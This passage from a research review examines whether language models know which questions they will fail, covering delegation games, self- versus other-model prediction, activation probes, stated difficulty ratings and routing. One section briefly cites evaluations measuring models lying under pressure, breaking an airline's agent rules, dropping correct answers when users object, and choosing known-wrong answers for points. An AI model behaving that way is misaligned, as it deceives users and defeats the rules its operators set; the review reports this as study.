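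Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation was 0.3. Many of the correlations were significantly above zero, but few models had significant correlations on all four sets. Newer models tended to do better. The newest model tested dates from August 2025, so current models may well exceed these figures.

A correlation of 0.3 is stronger than it seems, because the probability a model gave its chosen answer was an imperfect predictor of whether that answer was right, with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75. Even at an AUROC of 0.75, a model that gets half the questions right and delegates exactly those with the lowest probabilities would reach a correlation of only about 0.4.

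Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With four options, entropy is low when a model puts 97% on one of them and highest when it gives each 25%. After the same controls, the partial correlation between entropy and the choice to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. At least some models seem to act on their own uncertainty and not only on how hard a question would be for people.

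Outside signs of difficulty often mattered at least as much as a model's own uncertainty, and they were sometimes misleading. Of the question features that significantly predicted delegation, nearly 30% marked questions on which the models did better than usual. For instance, several models tended to delegate factual questions with a numerical answer, although they had scored above their average on those. A model judging difficulty by human standards would be expected to do this, since people find exact dates and quantities hard to remember. A model's choices can therefore depend on both its own uncertainty and an idea of difficulty borrowed from people.

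Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this knowledge well enough to score higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones. Some models tended not to delegate even when their teammate had a perfect record. A weak correlation in this game can therefore come from a habit of answering, a lack of self-knowledge, or both.

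Besides running the game, Ackerman asked the models directly how confident they were of getting each question right. Their stated confidence followed the outside signs of difficulty more closely than their choices in the game did, and in most cases it followed entropy less closely. A model can evidently have information about its own uncertainty that its stated ratings only partly reflect, so studies that rely on ratings alone may underestimate how much information models have about their own failures.

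Two objections remain. A model that can answer within the game might favour answering simply because a likely answer competes with the option to delegate, without judging its chances of being right. When Ackerman asked selected models only to decide, and to answer later, the effect shrank but generally survived. The second objection is harder to meet, because the game controls for guesses about what people find difficult but not for the failures of other models. Obscure facts make most language models uncertain, and a model whose choices followed this shared weakness would pass the test. The control for human difficulty was also missing for several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because their token probabilities weren't available.

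A second game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. Ackerman showed models a question from the earlier test, told them that their previous answer was wrong without revealing it, and asked for a different one. A model that could predict its previous answer would always change it. The best models changed their answers more often than when they were neutrally asked to answer again, but the increase was at most about half of what was possible. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed an increase on both multiple-choice sets that random guessing, implausible choices or added noise couldn't explain. Even a model that can predict its answer may not be able to detect that the answer is wrong, so success in this game doesn't show that a model can predict its failures.

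### Confidence beyond average difficulty

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler choice, whether to answer a question or decline it. Four models answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and later saw them again with the option to decline. Lower confidence the first time predicted declining the second time, even with question difficulty held constant. This effect was about ten times as large as the effects of the alternatives tested. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, boosting confidence by altering the model's internal activity made it decline less often, and suppressing confidence the same way made it decline more often.

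The study measured a question's difficulty by the share of 20 runs, with the answer options in different orders, in which GPT-4o answered correctly. For GPT-4o, this is its own success rate, which a difficulty rating based on its own failures should follow. Holding that rate constant leaves only how certain the model was with the options in one particular order. For the other three models, the measure is the success rate of one other model. The study had no human results, so it can't show how much of the models' confidence came from a question's difficulty for people.

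The models' stated confidence still predicted whether they declined when the regression included confidence calculated from token probabilities. This held for all four models, although stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model may therefore act on its own assessment of its chances even when its token probabilities predict its failures better.

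## Does a model know more about its own failures than another model does?

A model that correctly predicts it will fail a question may only have recognised that the question is hard for models in general. To test this, researchers have a second model predict the first one's failures. If the second model does just as well, predicting those failures doesn't require information that only the first model has, and a user could get the prediction from any capable model.

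Even if two models predict the first model's failures equally well, the first may still have information about itself that the second lacks, which researchers call privileged knowledge. The second model may be better at judging questions in general, which can make up for what it doesn't know about the first. The two may also fail so many of the same questions that a forecast for one works for the other.

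Researchers can obtain the forecast by training a model to make it, training a probe to read it from the model's internal activations, or asking the model in words. Training and probing show what information researchers can extract from a model, but not that the model uses this information when a user asks how hard a question is.

### Models trained to predict each other's failures

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether each of the two would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Qwen predicted its own results with 83.1% accuracy, and Llama predicted Qwen's with 82.8%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a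 model has little or no advantage over another model in predicting its own correctness.

These accuracies only weakly support that conclusion. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and Qwen 83.5%, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either trained model.

AUROC is more informative here, because always predicting success scores only 0.5. One model may still be the better forecaster, or have results that are easier to forecast. Both effects largely cancel if we compare the average score when each model predicts itself with the average when each predicts the other. The table makes this comparison for the pairs that Xiao and colleagues tested, and for an earlier test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The earlier test used trivia questions and two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture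 but different training text.

| Pair of models | Forecaster sees | AUROC, predicting itself | AUROC, predicting the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question | 0.755 | 0.743 | +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| A and B (Kadavath and colleagues) | Question | 0.868 | 0.855 | +0.013 |
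| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question and answer | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question and answer | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |

In all four pairs, self-prediction from the question alone scores slightly higher, but the differences are about as large as the noise. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.719 and 0.730 when predicting itself in two separate comparisons. The table is therefore at most weak evidence of privileged knowledge, and an advantage of 0.01 would make almost no practical difference.

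When the forecaster also sees the answer, models do slightly worse at judging themselves. Qwen2.5-72B judges Llama's answers much better than Llama does (0.875 against 0.788), which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. But such differences in knowledge should largely cancel out in the table. The remaining disadvantage may come from repeated mistakes, since a model that has learned something false will probably mark its own false answer as correct.

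Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training them to make forecasts. These models averaged an AUROC of 0.685 when predicting their own results and 0.694 when predicting one another's. Qwen3-8B was the best forecaster for each of the five models, including itself, but it predicted its own results less well than the others'.

They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. Given a question and an answer, this combined model was better at judging Qwen3-8B's answers than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record (0.867 against 0.835). It was also better at judging the answers of Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model whose record was not in its training data, than a copy trained on that record (0.876 against 0.853). The combined model was trained on about eight times as many examples, which probably explains part of its lead, and much of its skill must come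 from checking answers. But it was also about 2 percentage points more accurate when given only the question. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that models tend to succeed on the same questions.

### Shared failures can hide privileged knowledge

Ashuach and colleagues argue that this similarity makes tests that use all questions misleading. They used three models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. On average, two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On those questions, any sign that the outside model will answer correctly also predicts that the target model will.

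One study trained probes to predict a model's success from its own activations at the end of the question, before it answered, and other probes to predict the same results from the activations of outside models that had read the same question. On the full question sets, a model's own activations predicted its success better than outside models' activations only for Gemma, and only on factual questions. Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so its advantage may come from representing questions well rather than from knowledge of itself.

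The same probes gave a different result when scored only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On all three factual datasets, each model's own activations predicted its success better than any outside model's did. In mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage.

Training the probes on all the questions keeps them from learning to reverse the outside model's result, but the gap between the probes can then exaggerate how much the target's own activations add. Suppose an outside model's activations show perfectly whether that model will succeed and contain nothing else of use. A probe trained on them across all the questions learns that the two models usually succeed together, so it is wrong on every disagreement item. The outside model's information about itself therefore lowers the outside probe's score on this test. Even so, an advantage for all three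 models is hard to explain unless activations carry something specific to the model they come from.

The advantage is also smaller than the published figure of about 5% suggests. That figure is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own activations close:

(own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

When the outside sources include a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the three smaller models' advantages on factual questions are only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Gemma's advantage of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. This implies that the best outside probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same arithmetic, the probes trained on a model's own activations scored between about 0.50 and 0.57 across the factual datasets.

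Those scores are averages over the network's layers, including early ones that carry no such signal. At the best layer, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.081, but its own score was only about 0.56. The probes may have had little chance of doing better, because each model answered each question only once and some disagreements are probably near ties.

Kadavath and colleagues found a similar effect with a method that avoids the problem of a misled outside probe. They trained two models, A and B, to predict their own success, then compared the forecasts on questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average forecast of its own success was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, A's average was 41% and B's was 48%. Each model's forecasts therefore partly reflected its own results, although the difference was small.

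### Why recall might differ from reasoning

Whether a model knows an obscure fact depends partly on what was in its training text and what it retained. Another model may be unable to judge this from the question, but the first model's activations can change when it recalls the fact. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict its own success. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly, which rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer. The difficulty of a mathematics problem is easier to judge from its text, since any competent reader can see roughly how many steps it needs.

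The results from different layers fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own activations is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliable between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model, and then grows. Ashuach and colleagues interpret this as the model gradually retrieving a memory. In mathematics, they found no consistent advantage at any depth.

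The timing of the measurement could also explain the contrast, because the probes read the activations before the model writes anything. The models could write at most 32 tokens in answer to a factual question, so the outcome was probably almost settled before they began writing. In mathematics they could write up to 2,048 tokens, and the activations at the end of the question can't show an arithmetic slip the model will make hundreds of tokens later. Testing short mathematics problems that models answer without written working would help separate the two explanations.

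On GSM1K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the outside probes did better than the three smaller models' own probes, by 0.09 to 0.145 at the best layers. This is weak evidence that outside models hold more information about a model's failures. Each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems, and the comparison uses the best of several outside probes, which will sometimes score higher by chance.

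The contrast between facts and mathematics may not hold for today's strongest models, which are far larger than these. Qwen3-32B had a significant advantage on two of the three factual datasets and none on the third.

### A nearly identical model as the standard

The three models that Ashuach and colleagues compared come from different developers and were trained on different text. A second model trained on the same text as Gemma would probably have learned many of the same obscure facts, and its activations might predict Gemma's failures as well as Gemma's own do. The advantage on factual questions would then come more from the training text than from the individual model.

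Song and colleagues set a stricter standard, that a model must predict itself better than a nearly identical model can predict it. In their grammar experiment, they found no sign that models meet it. Even the correlation between a model's stated preferences and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. In a second experiment, on predicting the next word, they also found no advantage for a model's own statements. That experiment included meaningless text with no correct continuation, where a shared right answer could not have made the models agree.

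These experiments test whether a model's statements reflect its probabilities for sentences, not whether it can predict its failures. They also examine what a model says, so they don't contradict the finding that probes can read model-specific information from activations. None of the comparisons of failures described above meets the standard that Song and colleagues set. The pair of models that Kadavath and colleagues used comes closest, but the two had learned from different text.

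Researchers also disagree about whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models trained on the same responses. Song and colleagues object that the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-prediction even without that control. In the second study, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict each other's behaviour as accurately as their own.

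*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models do, but attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, without any awareness of its own processing. That would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a difficulty rating follows the model's failures. The stricter standard, which requires awareness of processing, matters for deciding whether to ask the model itself or a closely related model.

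### What models say about themselves

Only one of the nine evaluations that Blandfort and Pawar used measures ability. It records each model's accuracy in the 57 MMLU subjects, with 20 questions per subject. The others measure conduct, such as demographic bias, lying under pressure or breaking an airline's rules for its agents. Two of these use the same MMLU questions, but one counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, and the other counts how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points.

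The table shows how well different forecasts correlated with a model's results on subjects and situations held back for the final test.

| Basis of the forecast | Accuracy by subject | Average of all nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Description only, asked about "you" | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Description only, asked about AI agents in general | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Exact questions, asked about "you" | 0.43 | 0.24 |
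| Exact questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, averaged | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured results, averaged | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Other models' measured accuracy predicts a model's weak subjects about twice as well as the model's own forecast does. Averaging gives the other models an advantage, but models show little self-knowledge even when each forecast is scored separately. Forecasts about "you" correlated 0.43 with the forecaster's own accuracy and 0.40 with other models' accuracy.

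This near tie is weak evidence about whether models know which questions they will fail, because the models had mostly the same weak subjects. Averaging over a subject also hides differences between questions. Two models that each fail four of 20 law questions have the same accuracy in law, even if they fail entirely different questions. Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage on such questions, which one model fails and the other answers correctly.

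The results on conduct are more informative, because models differed more. In the test on airline rules, about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to individual models, yet models' forecasts about themselves correlated only 0.11 with their behaviour. This isn't necessarily a lack of self-knowledge, because the models had to predict a long interaction after seeing only the opening of each task. The final test also covered only seven situations per model.

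The main effect of first-person wording was to make forecasts more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models that had only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. Models also predicted higher accuracy for themselves, by 7 points with only a description and 2 points with the exact questions. These more favourable forecasts weren't necessarily overconfident, since models with only a description still underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points on average.

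Six models each read records of all six models' past results and predicted the results that were left out. On average, they did no better with their own record than with another model's. In a separate test, where the models saw neither records nor the exact questions, every other model forecast Llama 3.3 70B's weak subjects better than Llama did (0.29 to 0.50, against 0.07 for Llama).

One result suggests that a model's own difficulty with a question can affect its forecasts for other models. The six models saw the exact questions and predicted the accuracy of a named model. Their forecasts for themselves correlated 0.41 with their own accuracy. Their forecasts for others correlated 0.21 with the others' accuracy but 0.28 with the forecaster's own. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model reading a question processes it as if to answer it, and that this affects its forecast for any model.

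They attribute most of the gap between 0.41 and 0.21 to this effect, but by their own figures it explains only 0.07 of the 0.20. The rest could be self-knowledge or chance, since the test covered six models and 34 subjects. On the same 34 subjects, the models' forecasts about "you" had fitted their own accuracy better than other models' by 0.17, but that advantage shrank to 0.03 on the 23 subjects held back for the final test. If the effect is real, a model's rating of how hard a question is for students may also partly reflect the model's own difficulty with it.

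The most capable models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no clear improvement in predicting themselves, but the results are too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

None of these studies asks untrained models to rate each question's difficulty in words and then scores the ratings only on questions that one model gets wrong and another gets right. The effort ratings that Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected would allow a version of that test, though the models gave them after attempting the questions.

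## Do internal states encode the model's difficulty or people's?

To read difficulty from a model's activations, a researcher has to train a probe on a measure of difficulty that comes from people or from models. The researcher gives the model a few hundred problems of known difficulty and records its activations at one of the last tokens of each prompt, before the model begins its answer. At each layer, these activations are a list of up to several thousand numbers. The probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights chosen to best match the known difficulties. Training the probe doesn't change the model. The researcher uses some held-back problems to pick the best layer and token position, and ideally others for the final test.

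### Labels from people and labels from other models

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models, using three sets of problems from *Easy2Hard-Bench*. The difficulty labels come from people's results for two of the sets, the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a contest for school students, and the programming contest site Codeforces. The labels for the third, a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K, come from language models' results. The best Spearman correlations between the probes' predictions and these labels were 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K.

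Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode what people find difficult but struggle to predict what other models find difficult. Their comparison can't establish this, because the datasets differ in their questions as well as their labels. For Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, the scores were 0.87 on AMC and 0.59 on Codeforces, which both have human labels, and 0.54 on GSM8K. The gap between the two sets with human labels is therefore about six times the gap between Codeforces and GSM8K. The GSM8K score also doesn't measure how well a model's activations reflect its own failures, because the labels describe what other models find difficult.

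A model doesn't need to solve the problems well to encode how hard people find them, either. A coding model with half a billion parameters scored 0.84 on AMC, compared with 0.88 for a general model with 72 billion.

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked both signals while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. They fitted new probes after each training step. The model's accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The AMC probes held steady or improved, while the GSM8K probes got worse in the early and middle layers, in places by as much as half. With overall training progress held constant, test accuracy was higher at steps where the AMC probe was better and lower at steps where the GSM8K probe was better.

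They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens a model's representation of how hard problems are for people and overwrites its representation of how hard they are for the model itself. The evidence comes from one training run of one small model, and neighbouring training steps are so alike that the significance tests probably overstate its strength. The experiment also didn't measure whether the activations became better or worse at predicting the model's own failures.

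### The same problems with both labels

Lugoloobi and colleagues removed the main flaw by using AMC problems for both measures. They trained one probe on human difficulty and another on the model's own success rate. For comparison, they also trained a predictor that uses only TF-IDF word counts, which give less weight to words that occur in many problems. The table shows the Spearman correlations between predicted and true values.

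| Model | Human difficulty from activations | Human difficulty from word counts | Own success from activations | Own success from word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

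Difficulty for people is easier to read from every model's activations than difficulty for the model itself. Models may represent people's difficulty better than their own, but the gap could have other causes.

The wording of a contest problem predicts much of its difficulty for people. Predictions from word counts alone correlate with human difficulty at 0.72 to 0.74, perhaps because harder problems involve more advanced topics. Predictions from activations raise the correlation by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's own success. In shares of variance (squared correlations), the gains are 0.14 to 0.24 for human difficulty and 0.10 to 0.19 for the model's own success. Activations therefore improve on word counts by roughly the same amount in both cases.

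Human difficulty may also be easier to read from internal states in mathematics than in other subjects. Wang and colleagues mapped the embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) of SAT-type reading and writing questions and found easy, medium and hard ones mixed together. This is weak evidence, because a probe can find patterns that such a map doesn't show.

Another possible reason is noise in the success rates. Noise can't explain much of the gap for the Qwen models, which attempted each problem 50 times, but GPT-OSS-20B attempted each only five times. By the usual correction, noise would account for the whole difference between 0.40 and 0.83 only if GPT-OSS-20B's success rates on the high setting had a reliability of about 0.23. With average accuracy near 84%, that would mean its true success rates typically differed by only about 9 percentage points from problem to problem. That seems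 implausible for a set that includes both easy and hard contest problems, so noise probably explains only part of the gap.

### Does longer reasoning hide the signal?

As GPT-OSS-20B reasons longer, the correlation between its success rates and the predictions made from its activations falls from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the model's success becomes harder to predict from its activations. But the model also solves more of the problems, which leaves less variation to predict. If it always failed a share p of the problems and always solved the rest, even a perfect ranking would have a Spearman correlation of only √(3p(1 − p)) with its success rates. The table applies this formula to the AMC results.

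| Reasoning setting | Problems failed | Highest possible correlation | Actual correlation | Actual as a share of highest | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.7% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 22.2% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| High | 16.3% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Relative to its highest possible value, the correlation hardly falls. The real limits are somewhat higher, because the model solves some problems only part of the time, but high accuracy could still explain much of the drop. AUROC doesn't have this limit, and it also falls. For separate probes that predict whether the most common of five answers is wrong, it drops from 0.79 to 0.69 on nearly 3,000 test problems. So the signal itself seems to weaken somewhat, perhaps because the outcome depends more on what happens during the reasoning.

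The decline doesn't appear on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. On its 5,000 test problems, the AUROC was 0.85 on the low setting and 0.86 on the high one. The study's main figure, a fall in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64, is an average over three other sets of mathematics problems. About four fifths of that fall comes from AIME 2025, a contest with only 30 problems, and the model got two of them wrong on the high setting.

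### Predicting failures and choosing between models

A model's success is harder to decode from its activations than human difficulty is. Even so, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe trained on success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures on AMC better than human difficulty did at every reasoning setting. The correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 on the low setting to about 0.45 on the high one. The activations must therefore contain information about the model's failures that the human scores lack.

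That information may still be about language models in general. For instance, the probe could learn that models tend to do badly on problems that describe a figure in words, and another model's activations might identify such problems equally well. The study didn't compare the probe's predictions with other models' failures. Ashuach and colleagues found that in mathematics a model's own activations had no advantage over another's.

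Activations can also add little to such predictions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about 3 percentage points over the best baseline built from features of the prompt and the question's category. The paper argues that a model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world as well as on the model.

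Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes for routing, or choosing a model for each problem. Their router scored each model by its predicted chance of success minus its expected cost, with the cost weighted by how much the user cares about money, and picked the model with the highest score. The pool contained two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning settings.

On MATH, the router matched the 92.0% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B on high reasoning at about 70% lower cost. But using medium reasoning for every problem costs 71% less than high reasoning and still scores 91.4%, so the router adds less than one percentage point of accuracy at about the same cost.

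When cost was ignored, the router reached 93.1%, which is 1.1 points above the best single model. Perfect choices would have reached 95.7%. The probes must pick up some differences between models, because probes that followed only a difficulty shared by all the models would give little basis for choosing a generally weaker model on particular problems. Routing brought almost no benefit on GSM8K, where the cheaper of the 7-billion-parameter models already matched the best of the others.

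### Reasoning length as a sign of difficulty

The number of tokens a model writes while reasoning is another, visible signal of difficulty. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation, cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between reasoning length and the time people took on seven kinds of task. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on AMC problems that are hard for people, and that this link grew stronger as its reasoning budget increased.

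They conclude that reasoning length follows human difficulty rather than the model's own chance of failure. Their results don't separate the two, because the model also wrote more on problems it was less likely to solve, and this link grew stronger too. They would need to test whether length still follows human difficulty among problems the model solves equally often.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, tried to separate the model's difficulty from people's by comparing attempts at the same problem. Across 400 visual puzzles, reasoning length correlated at only 0.16 to 0.30 with the time people took. Among attempts at the same puzzle, failed ones tended to be longer than successful ones. On a set of 144 intuitive-reasoning questions, failed attempts were about 39% longer. A problem's difficulty for people is the same on every attempt, so the extra length must come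 from the model or the attempt.

Each model attempted each problem once, so Wang compared different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. On a third task, relational reasoning, the direction of the effect depended on which data the analysis included, and each model made only five to eight errors. People showed the opposite pattern on the visual puzzles. Their successful attempts lasted longer than failed ones, probably because some people gave up early.

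The result also depends on which human measure a study uses, since a question can divide people without taking them long to answer. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models judged how likely various statements were. Google's Gemini 3 reasoned longer on items where people's answers varied more, with a correlation of 0.50. The highest correlation between any model's reasoning length and people's response times was only 0.25.

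Defining difficulty by reasoning length can also give contradictory predictions of failure. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how long a model would reason about a problem, then used them to predict whether a model that had solved a problem would still answer correctly after the problem was changed. On 34 cases from competition problems, the model stayed correct more often on problems the probes rated easier (AUROC 0.88). On 137 cases from MATH, the pattern reversed (AUROC 0.35), apparently because one kind of change that often led to wrong answers was made more frequently to easy problems.

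### Why the rating may ignore what a probe can read

Probe predictions have a correlation of over 0.8 with human difficulty on AMC problems, while the stated ratings that Li and colleagues collected had an average correlation of 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Lugoloobi and Russell interpret this kind of contrast as a sign that models represent human difficulty well but struggle to state it. However, they collected no stated ratings from their 60 models, and the two figures come from different questions.

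The comparison also favours the probe, which is trained on hundreds of problems with known human difficulty, while a model asked for a rating usually gets no such examples. Word counts reach over 0.7 with the same training, even though they contain no knowledge of what people find difficult. A fairer test would give the model the labelled problems too, or calibrate the probe and the stated ratings on the same examples and then compare how well each predicts difficulty on the same new problems.

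A model's activations may contain information that the model doesn't use to produce its rating. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, x and y, with x equal to human difficulty. A probe could read human difficulty perfectly from x, but if the model's later layers calculated the rating from y, the rating could be unrelated to human difficulty. If x and y were correlated across problems, the rating would correlate with human difficulty without depending on x.

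Researchers distinguish these cases by steering, which means changing the activations along the direction a probe reads and checking whether the model's output changes. Ishraq and colleagues steered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by two standard deviations along their difficulty direction. The probes' readings in later layers changed as expected, but the length of the model's reasoning didn't. They tested only one direction, at one layer and one strength, so steering differently might have had an effect.

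Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy", which made its answers shorter and more accurate, though they report no comparison with random directions. Part of the gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself until it reached its length limit, which has no obvious connection with judging difficulty.

Experiments that adjust attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, need a comparison with random heads. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) chose heads that seemed to respond to difficulty and adjusted them to make problems look easier. In a check on a Qwen model, this lowered a new probe's difficulty reading by 0.135, but adjusting random heads in the same way lowered it by 0.370. In the two other models, adjusting the chosen heads lowered the reading more than adjusting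 random ones.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that removing all the difficulty information a linear probe could read did not weaken the link between a problem's difficulty and how the activations changed during reasoning. That link must therefore depend on something other than what the probe reads.

Other studies have steered the numbers a model states, although those numbers were not difficulty ratings. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two internal directions. Steering along one changed stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 9, by less than 1 point on average, while steering downwards along the other changed it by more than 2 points at almost every starting level. In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering along a probe's direction significantly shifted a model's rating of its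 own emotional state the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. Stated ratings can therefore depend on what a probe reads, but whether they do has to be tested in each case.

A model's stated confidence may also draw on different information from the confidence in its token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on activations from just before the answer. The probes explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in confidence calculated from token probabilities, and the two predictions were largely independent. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarizes Miao and Ungar's finding that the directions for stated confidence and for calibration are at right angles, like x and y in the example.

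*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) attributes overconfident forecasts more to poor self-report than to poor self-knowledge, because probes recovered better-calibrated confidence than the model stated. But a probe trained on real outcomes tends to be well calibrated whether or not the model uses the same information, so a well-calibrated probe alone is weak evidence that the model had a better forecast than the one it stated.

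### A probe and a stated rating on the same items

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Knowing Without Naming*. They gave models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and asked them to name each word. Before each attempt, the model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could pick the word out of four options. The table shows how well this rating and other signals predicted failure to name the word, with ranges across four models and two languages.

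| Signal | AUROC for naming failures |
|---|---|
| Stated rating, in a prompt designed to spread the answers | 0.50–0.59 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked the same question | 0.52–0.70 |
| Probe on activations | 0.58–0.72 |
| Word frequency, length and similar features, English | 0.60–0.61 |
| Word frequency, length and similar features, Chinese | 0.73–0.75 |
| Average failures of the five other models in the study | 0.86–0.93 |

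The probes did better than the stated ratings, but other models' failures did far better than either. Xia and colleagues therefore conclude that the probes mostly read difficulty that the models share. In Chinese, simple features of the words beat every probe. The study had no human results for these items, so it can't show how much of that difficulty people would also have.

The stated rating is at a disadvantage because it concerns recognizing a word rather than naming it. Models recognized most of the words they repeatedly failed to name, so a model could correctly give high ratings for recognition and still fail to name the words. That difference can't explain the gap between the first two rows, since both concern recognition. The probability of "Yes" reached an AUROC of 0.70, while the stated rating never exceeded 0.59.

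Some of that gap probably comes from turning a finely graded signal into a written number. Although prompted to use the full scale and avoid round numbers, the models gave only 3 to 19 different ratings across hundreds of items. The resulting ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5 when the underlying signal could have separated the tied items.

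## Where does a model's sense of difficulty come from, and can training change it?

A probe can show that a model's activations carry information about difficulty, but not how the model learned it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and on feedback, such as a reward for each correct solution to a mathematics problem. Either stage could teach a model which tasks are hard, and its ratings should differ depending on the source.

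| Possible source | What the ratings should look like | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty labels, exam levels and remarks in human text | They match a problem's reputation, even where people's results contradict it | Removing the name of the competition or the exam level |
| Wording that goes with hard problems | They rise with technical vocabulary or length | Rewriting the problem without changing the task |
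| Text about the weaknesses of earlier language models | They are too high for tasks that older models famously failed | Pretraining on newer text about models |
| Feedback on the model's own answers | They match its own failures better than other models' failures | Further post-training |

These sources are hard to separate, because difficult contest problems tend to use advanced vocabulary and a model may recognise a famous problem even without the contest's name. Only feedback on its own answers would make a model base its ratings on its own successes and failures. Ordinary post-training is not designed to do this, because it rewards a correct answer equally whether or not the model could have predicted its success.

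### Borrowing from text is an inference

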